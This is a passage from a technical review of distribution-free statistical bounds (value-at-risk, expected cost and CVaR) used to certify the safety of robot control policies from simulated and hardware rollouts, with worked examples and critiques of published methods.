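VaR certificates can also mislead when engineers add them up. Suppose two robots work independently, and each has a cost of 8 in 6% of runs and 1 otherwise. Each has a VaR of 1 at τ = 0.9, so the two VaRs sum to 2. But the probability that at least one robot has a high-cost run is 11.6%, so the VaR of their total cost is 9. VaR, unlike CVaR, is not *subadditive*, which means that the risk of a sum can exceed the sum of the risks. Akella and colleagues describe this in their survey as a limitation of VaR wherever risks need to be assessed jointly.

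### The scenario approach and the largest cost

Akella and colleagues arrived at their worst-score bound of March 2022 by another route, *scenario optimization*. This technique deals with optimization problems that have infinitely many constraints. It draws n constraints at random, solves the problem with those alone, and then bounds the probability ε that a fresh constraint rules out the solution. For a convex problem with d decision variables, the chance that this probability exceeds a chosen ε is at most

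Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, d−1.

To bound a VaR, the scenario approach starts from the problem of finding the smallest number that is at least as large as every cost the simulator can produce. Each rollout supplies one constraint, that the number be at least as large as that rollout's cost, so the solution to the sampled problem is the largest recorded cost. Because there is only one decision variable, the sum in the scenario bound has the single term (1−ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1−τ this is τⁿ, the error probability that the ranked rule assigns to k = n. The scenario bound is therefore the order-statistic bound with k = n.

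In the running example, the scenario limit is the largest cost, 8. It is valid at τ = 0.9 with 99.997% confidence, but the engineers asked for only 95%, for which the ranked rule gives a limit of 3. The largest cost is the right limit to use when τ is near the highest level that n rollouts can support, which is 0.97 for 100 rollouts at δ = 0.05. If τ stays fixed while n grows, the largest cost approaches the worst outcome the simulator can produce.

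Akella and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical test. They took 5,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, used the largest as an upper limit on VaR, and repeated this 30 times. The true VaR at τ = 0.99 is 2.33, and even the lowest of the 30 limits was 0.78 above it. At τ = 0.999, where 5,000 draws give 99.3% confidence, the lowest limit was only 0.07 above the true value.

### Tests on simulated and real robots

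Akella and colleagues then applied the method to a simulation of the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory where outside researchers can remotely operate small wheeled robots. Three robots had 30 seconds to come within 10 cm of their goals while staying at least 15 cm apart. Each run received a *robustness* score, which is positive when the robots meet both requirements. Higher scores are better, so the cost is the score with its sign reversed, and the lowest score in the batch becomes the limit.

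The goal was a limit that at least 97.25% of runs would meet, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. That takes 496 runs, and the experiment used 500. The worst score, which sets the limit, was 0.0103, just inside the safe range. Of 20,000 fresh runs, 0.13% scored below that limit, compared with the 2.75% allowed.

They repeated the procedure 50 times, and the limit was valid every time. The largest share of runs below a limit was 1.14%. With six robots instead of three, they again used 500 runs per batch, and the largest share was 1.46%. This agrees with the theory, in which the required number of runs does not depend on the number of robots. But the repetitions are a weak test of the stated error rate, because a method that failed in one batch out of a hundred would still have a 61% chance of passing all 50.

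A valid limit also does not guarantee a safe robot. In one of the 50 repetitions with three robots, the limit was −2.26. At least 97.25% of runs did score above −2.26, but negative scores are failures, so this bound cannot be used to certify safety.

Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, had already tried a version of the method on hardware. They based their score on a safety margin, such as the distance between robots minus the minimum allowed. At each time step they divided the new margin by the absolute value of the previous one, and they used the lowest ratio as the score. A negative ratio means that the robot broke the safety rule.

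On the real Robotarium, one of 100 runs broke the rule, although the same controller had passed in simulation. None of 400 further hardware runs contained a step with a lower ratio. This supports the limit on the worst score, but the limit itself was an unsafe value.

The second machine was a four-legged Unitree A1, which had to avoid four obstacles. Over 50 runs of 15 seconds each, the lowest ratio was 0.39, so the margin never fell below 39% of its previous value in a single step. From these 12.5 minutes of data, Akella and Ames concluded that the probability of an unsafe run was below 0.19%, with an error rate of one in a million.

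Fifty runs do not justify that figure. It comes from setting n to 7,500, the total number of time steps, but successive steps of one run are not independent draws. With n = 50 and the same error rate, the upper limit on the probability of an unsafe run is 24%. The later survey by Akella and colleagues correctly treats each run of the same experiment as one sample, and reports that at least 90% of runs are safe, with about 99.5% confidence.

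In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured how far a simple model's predictions were from the movements of the Robotarium robots and a quadruped, and added random disturbances of that size to the simulator. According to the survey, they ran each controller on hardware only after its worst score in 300 simulated runs was positive. This certifies with 95.1% confidence that 99% of simulated runs are safe. A further 20,000 simulated runs confirmed that the bounds were on the correct side of the VaR.

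Both systems reached their goals without a collision in every randomized hardware trial. This is encouraging, but certifying the 99% level from hardware alone would take 299 runs without a failure.

### The link to conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that put a guaranteed range around a new observation by ranking it among earlier ones. Vincent and colleagues adapted its tools for their VaR proof. Conformal prediction requires only that the data be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, which is a weaker condition than IID.

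If the engineers add one fresh rollout to their 100 and there are no ties, its cost is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The probability that it is at or below J(k) is therefore k/101. A 90% guarantee about the next run requires at least rank 91, since 91/101 is 90.1%. The VaR rule requires rank 96 because its guarantee is stronger.

The conformal guarantee averages over batches as well as over the next run. J(91) covers 95% of future runs for some batches and 85% for others, and the average is slightly above 90%. With continuous costs, J(91) covers less than 90% of future runs in 45% of batches. An engineer who will use one batch to approve one robot usually wants assurance about that batch, which the VaR bound provides. In at least 95% of batches, the reported cost covers at least 90% of future runs. This limit is higher than J(91) and covers 96/101, or about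 95%, of future runs on average.

### Removing the excess confidence

Ranks are whole numbers, so the guaranteed confidence jumps from 94.2% at rank 95 to 97.6% at rank 96. The engineers asked for 95%, so they have to use rank 96, which may give a higher limit than necessary.

Choosing the rank at random removes the excess. If a computer picks J(95) with probability 77.6% and J(96) otherwise, the error rate for continuous costs is

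0.776 × 5.76% + 0.224 × 2.37% = 5.0%.

Ties can only lower the error rate. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is slightly suboptimal and that statisticians have had an optimal one since 2005, but they prefer theirs for its simple form. Randomizing has the same drawback here as it does for the failure probability. It would change nothing in the running example, because the 95th and 96th costs are both 3.

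## Bounding expected cost

An upper bound on the expected cost, unlike one on value-at-risk, needs information that the rollouts can't supply, because a rare, very high cost can raise the expectation without appearing in the batch.

### Why the rollouts are not enough

A formula that computes an upper limit on expected cost from any n recorded costs, without using a cost ceiling, gives two policies the same limit if their recorded costs are identical. This holds even if one policy can produce a rare outcome that its batch missed and the other never produces that outcome.

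A rare outcome with probability p and cost M adds about p × M to the expected cost, but n rollouts all miss it with probability (1−p)ⁿ. A small enough p brings that probability arbitrarily close to 1, and a large enough M then pushes p × M above any finite bound computed from the rollouts. A formula for an upper bound on expected cost that has an error rate of at most δ for every possible distribution must therefore return infinity in at least a fraction 1−δ of batches, even for a harmless policy. Bahadur and Savage proved a general result of this kind in 1956, in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*.

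Budde and colleagues show that the textbook 95% confidence interval, based on the normal approximation, can fail badly. Their example is a small model whose expected reward of 1 comes entirely from a reward of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. Intervals computed from 500 runs each contained the true value only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance that 500 runs include the rare reward at least once.

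A cost ceiling solves the problem because M can no longer grow without limit. An alternative is to assume that the cost is *sub-Gaussian*, which means roughly that its tails shrink at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation s. The upper limit is then

sample mean + s √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ).

s must also come from outside the sample, since a sample that misses the rare outcome underestimates s. A ceiling on the cost is usually easier to justify for a robot.

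For expected cost, "distribution-free" therefore means that the bounds below hold for any distribution in which no cost exceeds the ceiling. The failure-probability bound needed no such condition because its outcomes are 0 or 1, and so never exceed 1.

### From a band around the CDF to a limit on the mean

The observed CDF gives, for each cost y, the fraction of recorded costs at or below y. At any one y, this fraction exceeds the true CDF by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²), by the inequality of Okamoto and Hoeffding. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives the same guarantee for all values of y at once, as long as δ is at most 0.5. Its three discoverers published it in 1956 with an unspecified constant, and Massart found the best constant in 1990. Setting the probability equal to δ gives the margin

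ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 100 rollouts and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.122, so with 95% confidence the true CDF is at most 0.122 below the observed CDF at every point. The region defined by this bound is called a one-sided *DKW band*.

The margin doesn't depend on the policy. If the costs are continuous, replacing each cost J by CDF(J) turns the batch into uniform draws between 0 and 1 and leaves the gaps between the observed and true CDFs unchanged. The largest gap therefore has the same distribution for every policy, and ties can only make it smaller.

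A band around the CDF also limits the mean. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, draw the mean as the area above the CDF, for a variable between 0 and 1. Lowering the curve enlarges that area, so the lowest curve in the band has the highest mean. To find it, the engineers subtract ε from the observed CDF, replace any negative values by zero, and raise the curve to 1 at the ceiling. In effect, they take a fraction ε of the probability away from the lowest recorded costs and move it to the ceiling:

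| Cost | Share of recorded runs | Share after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |
| 8 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 (ceiling) | 0% | 12.2% |

The mean of the last column is 2.40, compared with a sample mean of 1.30. The engineers can state with 95% confidence that the policy's expected cost is at most 2.40. In general, the limit is

ε·Jmax + (k/n − ε)·J(k) + (1/n)·( J(k+1) + … + J(n) ),

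where Jmax is the ceiling and k is the smallest whole number with k/n ≥ ε. Here k is 13, so the formula drops the 12 lowest costs and about a quarter of the weight of the 13th. The limit can be too low only if the true CDF leaves the band, which happens in at most a fraction δ of batches.

Anderson published this construction in 1969, and the formula of Vincent and colleagues is his bound rewritten. The DKW margin is slightly wider than necessary. An exact calculation for 100 rollouts gives a margin of 0.121, which would lower the limit to 2.39.

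Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler limit for costs between a known floor Jmin and the ceiling:

sample mean + ε·(Jmax − Jmin).

If the engineers know only that costs lie between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's limit is 2.52. The band limit has the same form but replaces the floor with the average of the lowest fraction ε of recorded costs, which are the ones moved to the ceiling. That average can't be below the floor, so the band limit is never higher than Hoeffding's. In the dataset the average is 1, so the margin is 0.122 × 9 instead of 0.122 × 10. If the engineers also knew that no run can cost less than 1, the two limits would be equal. If they knew only that costs lie between −10 and 10, Hoeffding's limit would rise to 3.75 and the band limit would stay at 2.40.

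### Where the ceiling comes from

The trajectory cost is a sum over time steps, so bounding the cost of each step also bounds the total. If the cost is at most 0.09 for each of 100 steps and at most 1 for the final state, the total cost of any rollout is at most 10. When the robot's states and actions have fixed ranges, engineers can often derive the per-step bound from the cost formula.

Ceilings found this way tend to be loose, because a real run rarely incurs the maximum cost at every step. A loose ceiling still gives a valid limit, but the limit is higher and takes more rollouts to tighten. If the engineers of the running example could guarantee only a ceiling of 100, their limit would be 13.4 instead of 2.40, and 12.2 of the 13.4 would come from the probability moved to the ceiling. Bringing the limit within 0.1 of the sample mean takes about 12,000 rollouts with a ceiling of 10 and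 about 1.5 million with a ceiling of 100, if the recorded costs keep the same proportions.

The alternative is *clipping*, which replaces any cost above a chosen limit with that limit. Vincent and colleagues clipped costs in their MuJoCo experiments. For the simulated ant, they clipped the total cost over 20 steps to between −40 and 0, where negative costs represent rewards for moving forward.

Clipping always gives the cost an upper bound, but the certificate then covers the expected clipped cost, not the true expected cost. If a collision costs 500 and happens in 1% of runs, collisions add 5 to the true expected cost but only 0.1 to the expected cost clipped at 10. A limit of 2.40 on the expected clipped cost may therefore be valid while the true expected cost is above 6. The certificate should include a statement that every run costing more than 10 is counted as 10. A separate limit on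 the probability of clipping makes it more informative. If none of the 100 rollouts costs more than 10, the Clopper–Pearson limit on that probability is 2.95%, or slightly more if the two limits share one δ. Neither limit bounds how much the clipped runs actually cost.

Because the DKW band covers the CDF at every cost at once, the engineers can compute limits for several clipping levels from the same batch, and all of them hold together with 95% confidence. For example, when costs are clipped at 8, their expected value is at most 2.16. With Hoeffding's inequality, the engineers would have to choose the clipping level before looking at the costs or divide δ among the levels.

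### Reading value-at-risk off the same band

The band also gives an upper limit on VaR(τ), which is the smallest cost at which the lowered CDF reaches τ. For the dataset, the lowered CDF is 0.778 at cost 1, 0.858 at cost 3 and 0.878 at cost 8. It reaches 0.9 only at 10, so the limit at τ = 0.9 is no tighter than the cost ceiling the engineers knew before running any rollouts. The ranked list gave 3 at that level. At τ = 0.8, the band gives 3 and the ranked list gives 1.

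The band is looser than the ranked list because it must hold for the whole CDF and has the same width everywhere. An observed fraction varies most from batch to batch when the true value is near one half, and much less when it is near 0.9 or 0.99. The binomial calculation behind the ranked list uses the actual variation at τ. At 95% confidence, the band needs 150 rollouts to give a limit below the ceiling at τ = 0.9 and 14,979 at τ = 0.99, while the ranked list needs 29 and 299.

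*Risk verification of stochastic systems with neural network controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses a VaR bound derived from a confidence band. According to Vincent and colleagues, the order-statistic bound is always less conservative. The band is still useful when engineers want to inspect the whole cost distribution before choosing τ, since its bounds hold for all τ simultaneously.

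### Tighter limits on the mean

The band limit on the mean is also looser than necessary. If all 100 runs cost 1 and the ceiling is 10, the band gives a limit of 2.10. A policy that costs 10 in just under 2.95% of runs and 1 in the rest would produce such a batch more than 5% of the time. Its expected cost is nearly 1.27, so no valid fixed rule can give a lower limit for this batch. The band's limit is higher because it moves 12.2% of the probability to the ceiling, about four times the unavoidable 2.95%.

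One way to reduce the margin is to use the variance of the costs. Budde and colleagues reject Bennett's inequality, which requires the true variance, because the engineers don't know it. The obvious safe substitute, a quarter of the squared range, makes the result worse than Hoeffding's. Maurer and Pontil solved this problem in 2009 by bounding the variance from the same sample. Their *empirical Bernstein* limit is

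sample mean + √( 2v ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7(Jmax − Jmin) ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)),

where v is the sample variance. Dietrich and colleagues' limit for importance sampling has the same form. The range appears only in the last term, which shrinks like 1/n, so a loose ceiling does little harm once n is large. For small n, the last term dominates. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, say that Anderson's bound is usually much tighter in practice unless the variance is tiny compared with the range and the sample is large enough.

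*Betting* bounds adapt to the data in a different way. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed them in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). A simple version for an upper limit works as follows:

1. Take a candidate value m for the expected cost, and imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each rollout, the gambler bets that the cost will be below m. A rollout with cost J multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(m − J), where λ sets the size of the bet.
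3. Rule out m if the final wealth reaches 1/δ. The limit is the largest m that remains.

If the expected cost is m, the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair, so the expected final wealth is also 1. If the wealth is always nonnegative, it then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. When costs are nonnegative, any λ up to 1/Jmax keeps the wealth nonnegative.

With λ = 0.1, the wealth in the running example at m = 1.70 is 1.07⁹⁰ × 0.87⁸ × 0.37² ≈ 19.8, just short of the 20 needed to rule out 1.70. At m = 1.71 the wealth passes 20, so the limit is 1.70, much lower than the band's 2.40.

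The next table compares the methods for a floor of 0 and δ = 0.05. The last column is for 10,000 rollouts with the same proportions of costs. The bet sizes are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.02 from left to right.

| Method | 100 rollouts, ceiling 10 | 100 rollouts, ceiling 100 | 10,000 rollouts, ceiling 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2.52 | 13.54 | 1.42 |
| DKW band (Anderson) | 2.40 | 13.42 | 1.41 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.47 | 10.29 | 1.34 |
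| Betting with a fixed λ | 1.70 | 4.35 | 1.33 |

Betting gives the lowest limit in every column, and its advantage is greatest when the ceiling is loose. These figures slightly overstate that advantage because they use suitable bet sizes. The engineers must fix λ before the rollouts, and a poor choice loosens the limit. With λ = 0.02, the limit for the original 100 rollouts would be 2.83, worse than Hoeffding's. With λ = 0.1, the limit would settle near 1.40 as rollouts were added, instead of approaching the mean of 1.30. Trying several values of λ and reporting the lowest limit would invalidate the guarantee.

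The gambler may, however, adjust each bet using earlier rollouts, since a bet is still fair when its size depends only on the past. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed strategies that do this. On draws from a skewed distribution with a small variance, their betting intervals adapted to both features and outperformed the other methods. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting. Betting also gives limits that stay valid if the engineers stop the rollouts early.

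Phan and colleagues designed their bound for small batches. It uses the fact that, for continuous costs, the true CDF values at the n recorded costs behave like n uniform random numbers. The engineers first choose a rule that ranks all possible batches from low to high. A computer then draws n uniform numbers, sorts them, and uses them as the CDF values at a batch's sorted costs, with the remaining probability placed at the cost ceiling. It finds the highest mean that these values give for any batch ranked no higher than the observed one. The computer repeats this for many draws, and the bound is the 1−δ quantile of the results.

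With a suitable ranking rule, this limit is never higher than Anderson's, and in simulations it was substantially lower for many distributions. For 0-or-1 outcomes, it equals the Clopper–Pearson limit. If the cost has a known ceiling but no known floor, this version of the bound is the same as Anderson's.

Learned-Miller and Thomas had earlier studied a simpler version, which Gaffke proposed in 2005. It skips the search over other batches and uses only the recorded costs. On the running example it gives 1.64, lower than any limit in the first column of the table. However, when Phan and colleagues reviewed the bound in 2021, it was still a conjecture that it had the stated coverage, and without a proof it isn't suitable for a certificate.

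Vincent and colleagues found their expected-cost bound the least conservative of those they compared from the robotics and statistics literature, but they did not test betting or the small-sample bound. The band has a short formula, requires no choice of bet size, and can also bound the average over the worst outcomes. For expected cost alone, betting seems the better choice when the ceiling is loose or rollouts are hard to collect.

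### Bounding path rewards in model checking

The same problem arises in statistical model checking with the total reward that a system collects along a simulated path. This reward often represents a cost, such as energy used or messages sent. Budde and colleagues looked at how the tools handle it. When the number of runs is fixed in advance, Cosmos and Plasma Lab use Hoeffding's inequality if the reward has an obvious upper limit. PRISM and UPPAAL SMC use Student's t-distribution, and the previous version of MODES used the normal approximation. Without an obvious limit, Cosmos also uses a normal interval, and Plasma Lab reports the average with no error margin.

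Coverage also fell below 95% outside contrived examples, in some of 44 benchmark cases, but the shortfall was modest. For each case, 95% intervals were computed from 1,000 runs, and this was repeated 5,000 times. The normal interval's coverage was significantly below 95% in 10 cases, with a minimum of 90.8%, and that of Student's t in 9, with a minimum of 90.2%. The DKW interval's coverage was never below 99.9%, which confirms that it is valid but wider than necessary.

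Their own method first finds an upper bound on a path's total reward. If no state gives a reward above r and the path has c steps after its starting state, the total is at most (c+1)·r. A model checker can usually find such an r from the text of the model, without exploring all its states. The current version of MODES combines this bound on the total with the DKW band.

On the same benchmarks, with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as the DKW intervals (the theoretical maximum is 2). This ratio overstates the benefit of DKW for a cost certificate, which would use the upper end of the interval. The upper ends were similar for the two methods. The ceilings were loose, and most of the improvement was at the lower end.

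When paths have no fixed length, the total cost may have no upper bound even if its mean is finite. Suppose a robot repeats a task until it succeeds, and each attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability one half. The expected cost is 2, but the robot could fail any number of times first. Budde and colleagues prove that the expected reward of a finite model can still be bounded, given bounds on its number of states, largest reward and smallest transition probability. They find a path length beyond which longer paths add only a negligible amount to the mean. The resulting lengths are enormous. Even a model with 5 states and a smallest transition probability of 0.05 requires more than 100 million blocks of 5 steps.

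The paper's practical solution for such cases is a lower limit, which requires only that rewards are never negative. It uses the other side of the band to move a fraction ε of the probability from the highest recorded values down to zero. On the benchmarks, the gap between this limit and the true value shrank by an average factor of 2.6 for each tenfold increase in runs. A one-sided version gives 0.88 for the running example. A lower limit can prove that a policy's expected cost is too high, but not that it is low enough. Engineers who need an upper limit can end every rollout after a fixed number of steps, which restores the ceiling, but the certificate then covers only the cost up to that time limit.

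### A neural controller compared with an optimizer

In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) use Hoeffding's inequality to compare two controllers. Nonlinear model predictive control is slow because it solves an optimization problem at every time step to plan the next actions, so they trained a neural network to propose the plan instead. A filter accepts a proposal only if it satisfies the constraints and doesn't cost much more than a stored backup plan, and otherwise uses the backup. A proof covers safety under stated assumptions, but it doesn't show how close the cost comes to the full optimizer's.

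They ran both controllers from the same random starting states and scored each episode as the difference between the two total costs divided by the larger one. With nonnegative costs, this ratio is at most 1 by definition. If either controller failed to complete an episode, the score was 1. They also recorded the fraction of time steps at which the filter accepted the network's proposal.

With 3,000 episodes and δ = 0.05 split between the two measures, the margin was 0.0248. For a simulated robot arm reaching into a shelf, the certified bounds were at most 2.8% for the expected cost difference and at least 94.3% for the expected acceptance rate. These bounds hold for each trained network separately, and only for starting states from which the full optimizer finds a feasible plan.

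Nearly all of the 2.8% is the margin added by Hoeffding's inequality. The average cost difference in the arm episodes was only about 0.3%, with a standard deviation of similar size. An empirical Bernstein limit from the same 3,000 episodes would be roughly 0.7%.

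## Bounding conditional value-at-risk

The limit of 2.40 on the running example's expected cost applies to an average over all runs, most of which go well. A limit on CVaR, which concerns only the worst runs, comes from the same lowered CDF but takes many more rollouts to tighten.

### From the whole distribution to its tail

CVaR(τ) is the average of the VaR over all levels from τ to 1. If upper limits on the VaR hold at all these levels at once, their average is an upper limit on the CVaR. The lowered CDF provides such limits because, whenever the true CDF lies inside the DKW band, every VaR read off the lowered curve is at least as high as the true one. The ranked-list limits can't be averaged this way because each one's guarantee covers only a single level.

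Vincent and colleagues average these limits from τ to 1 and obtain

1/(1−τ) × [ ε·Jmax + (k/n − ε − τ)·J(k) + (1/n)·( J(k+1) + … + J(n) ) ],

where Jmax is the cost ceiling, ε is again √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), and k is the smallest whole number with k/n ≥ τ + ε. The error rate δ can be at most 0.5. Setting τ = 0 gives the limit on expected cost.

For the running example with τ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.122 and k is 93. The band moves 12.2% of the probability to the ceiling, and all of it lands in the worst fifth:

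| Cost | Share of the worst fifth, as recorded | Share after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 (ceiling) | 0% | 61.2% |

The average of the last column is 7.78, compared with an empirical CVaR of 2.5. The ceiling accounts for 6.12 of the 7.78, although no recorded run had a cost of 10.

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrite the formula in a way that makes the ceiling's influence easier to see:

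ε/(1−τ) × Jmax + (1 − ε/(1−τ)) × (empirical CVaR at level τ + ε).

The bound on expected cost gives the ceiling a weight of ε. Conditional value-at-risk averages only the worst 1−τ of outcomes, so the ceiling's weight rises to ε/(1−τ). The remaining weight goes to the average over a smaller, higher-cost part of the recorded tail. In the example, that average is 4.29.

If ε is 1−τ or more, the moved probability fills the entire tail and the limit is simply the ceiling. Avoiding this takes

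n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(1−τ)²)

rollouts, the same minimum as for a VaR limit from the band. At δ = 0.05 that is 38 for τ = 0.8, 150 for τ = 0.9 and 600 for τ = 0.95. These are bare minimums: with 38 rollouts at τ = 0.8, the ceiling still has a weight of 99%.

The next table shows how the limit falls as n grows, if the recorded costs keep the same proportions:

| Rollouts | Limit on CVaR at τ = 0.8 | Part due to the ceiling | Limit on expected cost |
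|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.78 | 6.12 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 4.24 | 1.94 | 1.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.05 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| 100,000 | 2.67 | 0.19 | 1.33 |

Bringing the CVaR limit within 0.1 of the empirical value takes about 303,000 rollouts, compared with about 12,000 for the limit on expected cost. The ratio is 1/(1−τ)², or 25 here. A loose cost ceiling also raises the CVaR limit more than it raises the limit on expected cost. With a ceiling of 100 instead of 10, the CVaR limit from the original 100 rollouts would be 62.9.

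### Earlier bounds for costs with a ceiling

Brown published the first finite-sample bounds for CVaR in 2007. As Pariente and Indelman state his result, it requires a continuous cost distribution with a known floor and ceiling. The upper limit is the empirical CVaR plus

(Jmax − Jmin) × √( 5 ln(3/δ) / ((1−τ)n) ).

For the running example with a floor of 0, the margin is 10.1, which gives a limit of 12.6. The engineers would do better to quote the ceiling. The dataset also has many ties, which violate the continuity assumption.

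Wang and Gao refined Brown's result in 2010, and Thomas and Learned-Miller improved on both in 2019. According to Vincent and colleagues, all three results need bounds on the range of the cost. For an upper limit, Thomas and Learned-Miller need only the ceiling, with no floor and no continuity assumption. Their formula starts at the ceiling and subtracts an amount for each gap between neighboring costs in the sorted list:

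Jmax − 1/(1−τ) × Σ ( J(i+1) − J(i) ) × max(i/n − ε − τ, 0), summed over i = 1, …, n,

with J(n+1) set to the ceiling. In the running example only two gaps count, the one from 3 to 8 and the one from 8 to 10. The result is 10 − (5 × 0.0576 + 2 × 0.0776)/0.2, which is again 7.78, as the two formulas are equivalent.

Pariente and Indelman describe the 2019 bounds as tighter than Brown's, which is usually but not always true of the upper limit. Brown's margin grows like 1/√(1−τ) as τ approaches 1, while the band's grows like 1/(1−τ). With a million rollouts, τ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, Brown's margin is 4.5% of the range from floor to ceiling, and the band's is about 12% of the distance from the VaR to the ceiling. Brown's limit is then lower if the costs are continuous and the VaR is low in the range.

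### Costs without a ceiling

When the cost has no known upper bound, bounding CVaR requires an assumption about the tail instead. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, studied sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential costs; the tails of sub-exponential costs can be as heavy as an exponential distribution's. They also assume that the CDF is continuous and strictly increasing. The constants in their error bound depend on the probability density near the VaR, which engineers who have only rollouts don't know.

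Their CVaR theorems also bound the estimation error in the wrong direction for a safety certificate. They limit the probability that the empirical CVaR overestimates the true CVaR by a given amount, but an upper bound on the true CVaR requires limiting the probability of an underestimate.

The sub-Gaussian theorem in this 2018 version also has contradictory conditions. It requires the sub-Gaussian parameter s to be smaller than (v−μ)/√(2 ln(1/(1−τ))), where μ is the expected cost and v is the VaR. But the probability of a cost of v or more is 1−τ, and the standard tail inequality for sub-Gaussian costs caps that probability at e^(−(v−μ)²/(2s²)). This means s must be at least (v−μ)/√(2 ln(1/(1−τ))).

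Vincent and colleagues mention later work by Prashanth and Bhat (2022) that improves on these results with a different technique, but they still use an upper bound on the cost in their own certificates.

### Bounding the tail through an expected value

CVaR can also be written as an expected value, which opens a different route to a limit. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR(τ) is the smallest value, over all thresholds w, of

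w + E[ max(J − w, 0) ] / (1−τ).

The expectation is the average amount by which the cost exceeds w, counting runs below w as zero. In the dataset, the best threshold is w = 1, where the average excess is 0.3, so the formula gives 1 + 0.3/0.2 = 2.5.

Akella, Burdick and colleagues use this kind of formula to bound a whole family of *coherent* risk measures. A coherent measure has four properties:

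- Adding a constant to every cost adds the same constant to the risk.
- Multiplying every cost by a nonnegative factor multiplies the risk by that factor.
- A policy that never costs more than another has no higher risk.
- The risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks.

VaR lacks the last property. CVaR has all four, and so does *entropic value-at-risk* (EVaR), which puts even more weight on extreme costs. For the dataset at τ = 0.8, the empirical VaR, CVaR and EVaR are 1, 2.5 and 5.2.

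The method needs a ceiling and only one of the recorded costs, the largest. With probability at least 1−δ, at most a fraction p = 1 − δ^(1/n) of future runs will cost more than the largest recorded cost. The bound therefore treats a fraction p of runs as if they cost the ceiling and all the others as if they cost the recorded maximum. For CVaR this works out to

J(n) + p/(1−τ) × (Jmax − J(n)), if p is below 1−τ.

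We can pick the threshold w that gives the lowest limit, although trying several bounds and reporting the best is normally invalid. The limits for all values of w rest on the same statement about the largest cost, so if that statement is true, they all hold.

In the running example, p is 2.95%, and the largest-cost method gives a limit of 8.30 at τ = 0.8, slightly worse than the band's 7.78. More rollouts would not help much, since this limit can never fall below the largest recorded cost. At τ = 0.9, the largest-cost method gives 8.59, while the band gives 10 because 100 rollouts are too few for it. The largest-cost method needs only 29 rollouts at that level, compared with 150 for the band.

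A tighter bound on the expected excess gives a tighter bound on CVaR, and the betting method from the previous section may provide one. If the engineers fix w = 1 and a bet size of 0.1 before the rollouts, the expected excess is at most 0.70 with 95% confidence, so the CVaR at τ = 0.8 is at most 1 + 0.70/0.2 = 4.5.

| Method, 100 rollouts, δ = 0.05 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical CVaR (no guarantee) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
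| Brown | no limit below 10 | no limit below 10 |
| DKW band | 7.78 | no limit below 10 |
| Largest cost | 8.30 | 8.59 |
| Betting, w = 1 | 4.50 | 8.01 |
| Betting, w = 3 | 5.20 | 7.39 |

The betting rows somewhat overstate how well that method performs, because both thresholds and the bet size suit this dataset. A badly chosen threshold still gives a valid limit, but a higher one. For a single level τ fixed in advance, betting on the excess looks like the better choice. The band is more useful when the engineers want to see the data before deciding what to report.

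### Borrowing another distribution

Pariente and Indelman reached their weighted-average formula by solving a more general problem. Let X be the cost of interest and Y another random cost that is easier to study. If the CDF of Y exceeds that of X by at most ε at every point, then

CVaR(τ) of X ≤ ε/(1−τ) × ceiling + (1 − ε/(1−τ)) × CVaR(τ+ε) of Y,

provided ε is below 1−τ. The ceiling must hold for both X and Y. The usual limit is the special case in which Y is a random draw from the recorded costs, because the DKW inequality then supplies ε. On the seven test distributions that Thomas and Learned-Miller had used, the two versions coincided exactly.

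The general form lets engineers run a fast, simplified model and still bound the risk under a slow, detailed one. With n runs of the fast model, the margin is the difference between the two models plus the usual DKW margin. As n grows, the bound approaches the formula's value for Y rather than the true CVaR of X, because extra runs don't reduce the difference between the models.

Pariente and Indelman tried this on a mixture of five normal distributions, cut off at −1 and 1, using a single truncated normal as the stand-in. Sampling the stand-in and computing the bounds was about 3.2 times as fast as sampling the mixture and estimating its CVaR.

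However, the result depends on knowing ε. In the experiment, ε was estimated by simulating both distributions and taking the largest difference between their binned CDFs. δ doesn't cover the error in this estimate, and the estimate requires samples from the slow model, which the method is supposed to avoid. The approach makes most sense when ε comes from a proof, or when one careful comparison of the models can be reused for many later certificates.

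### Several certificates from one band

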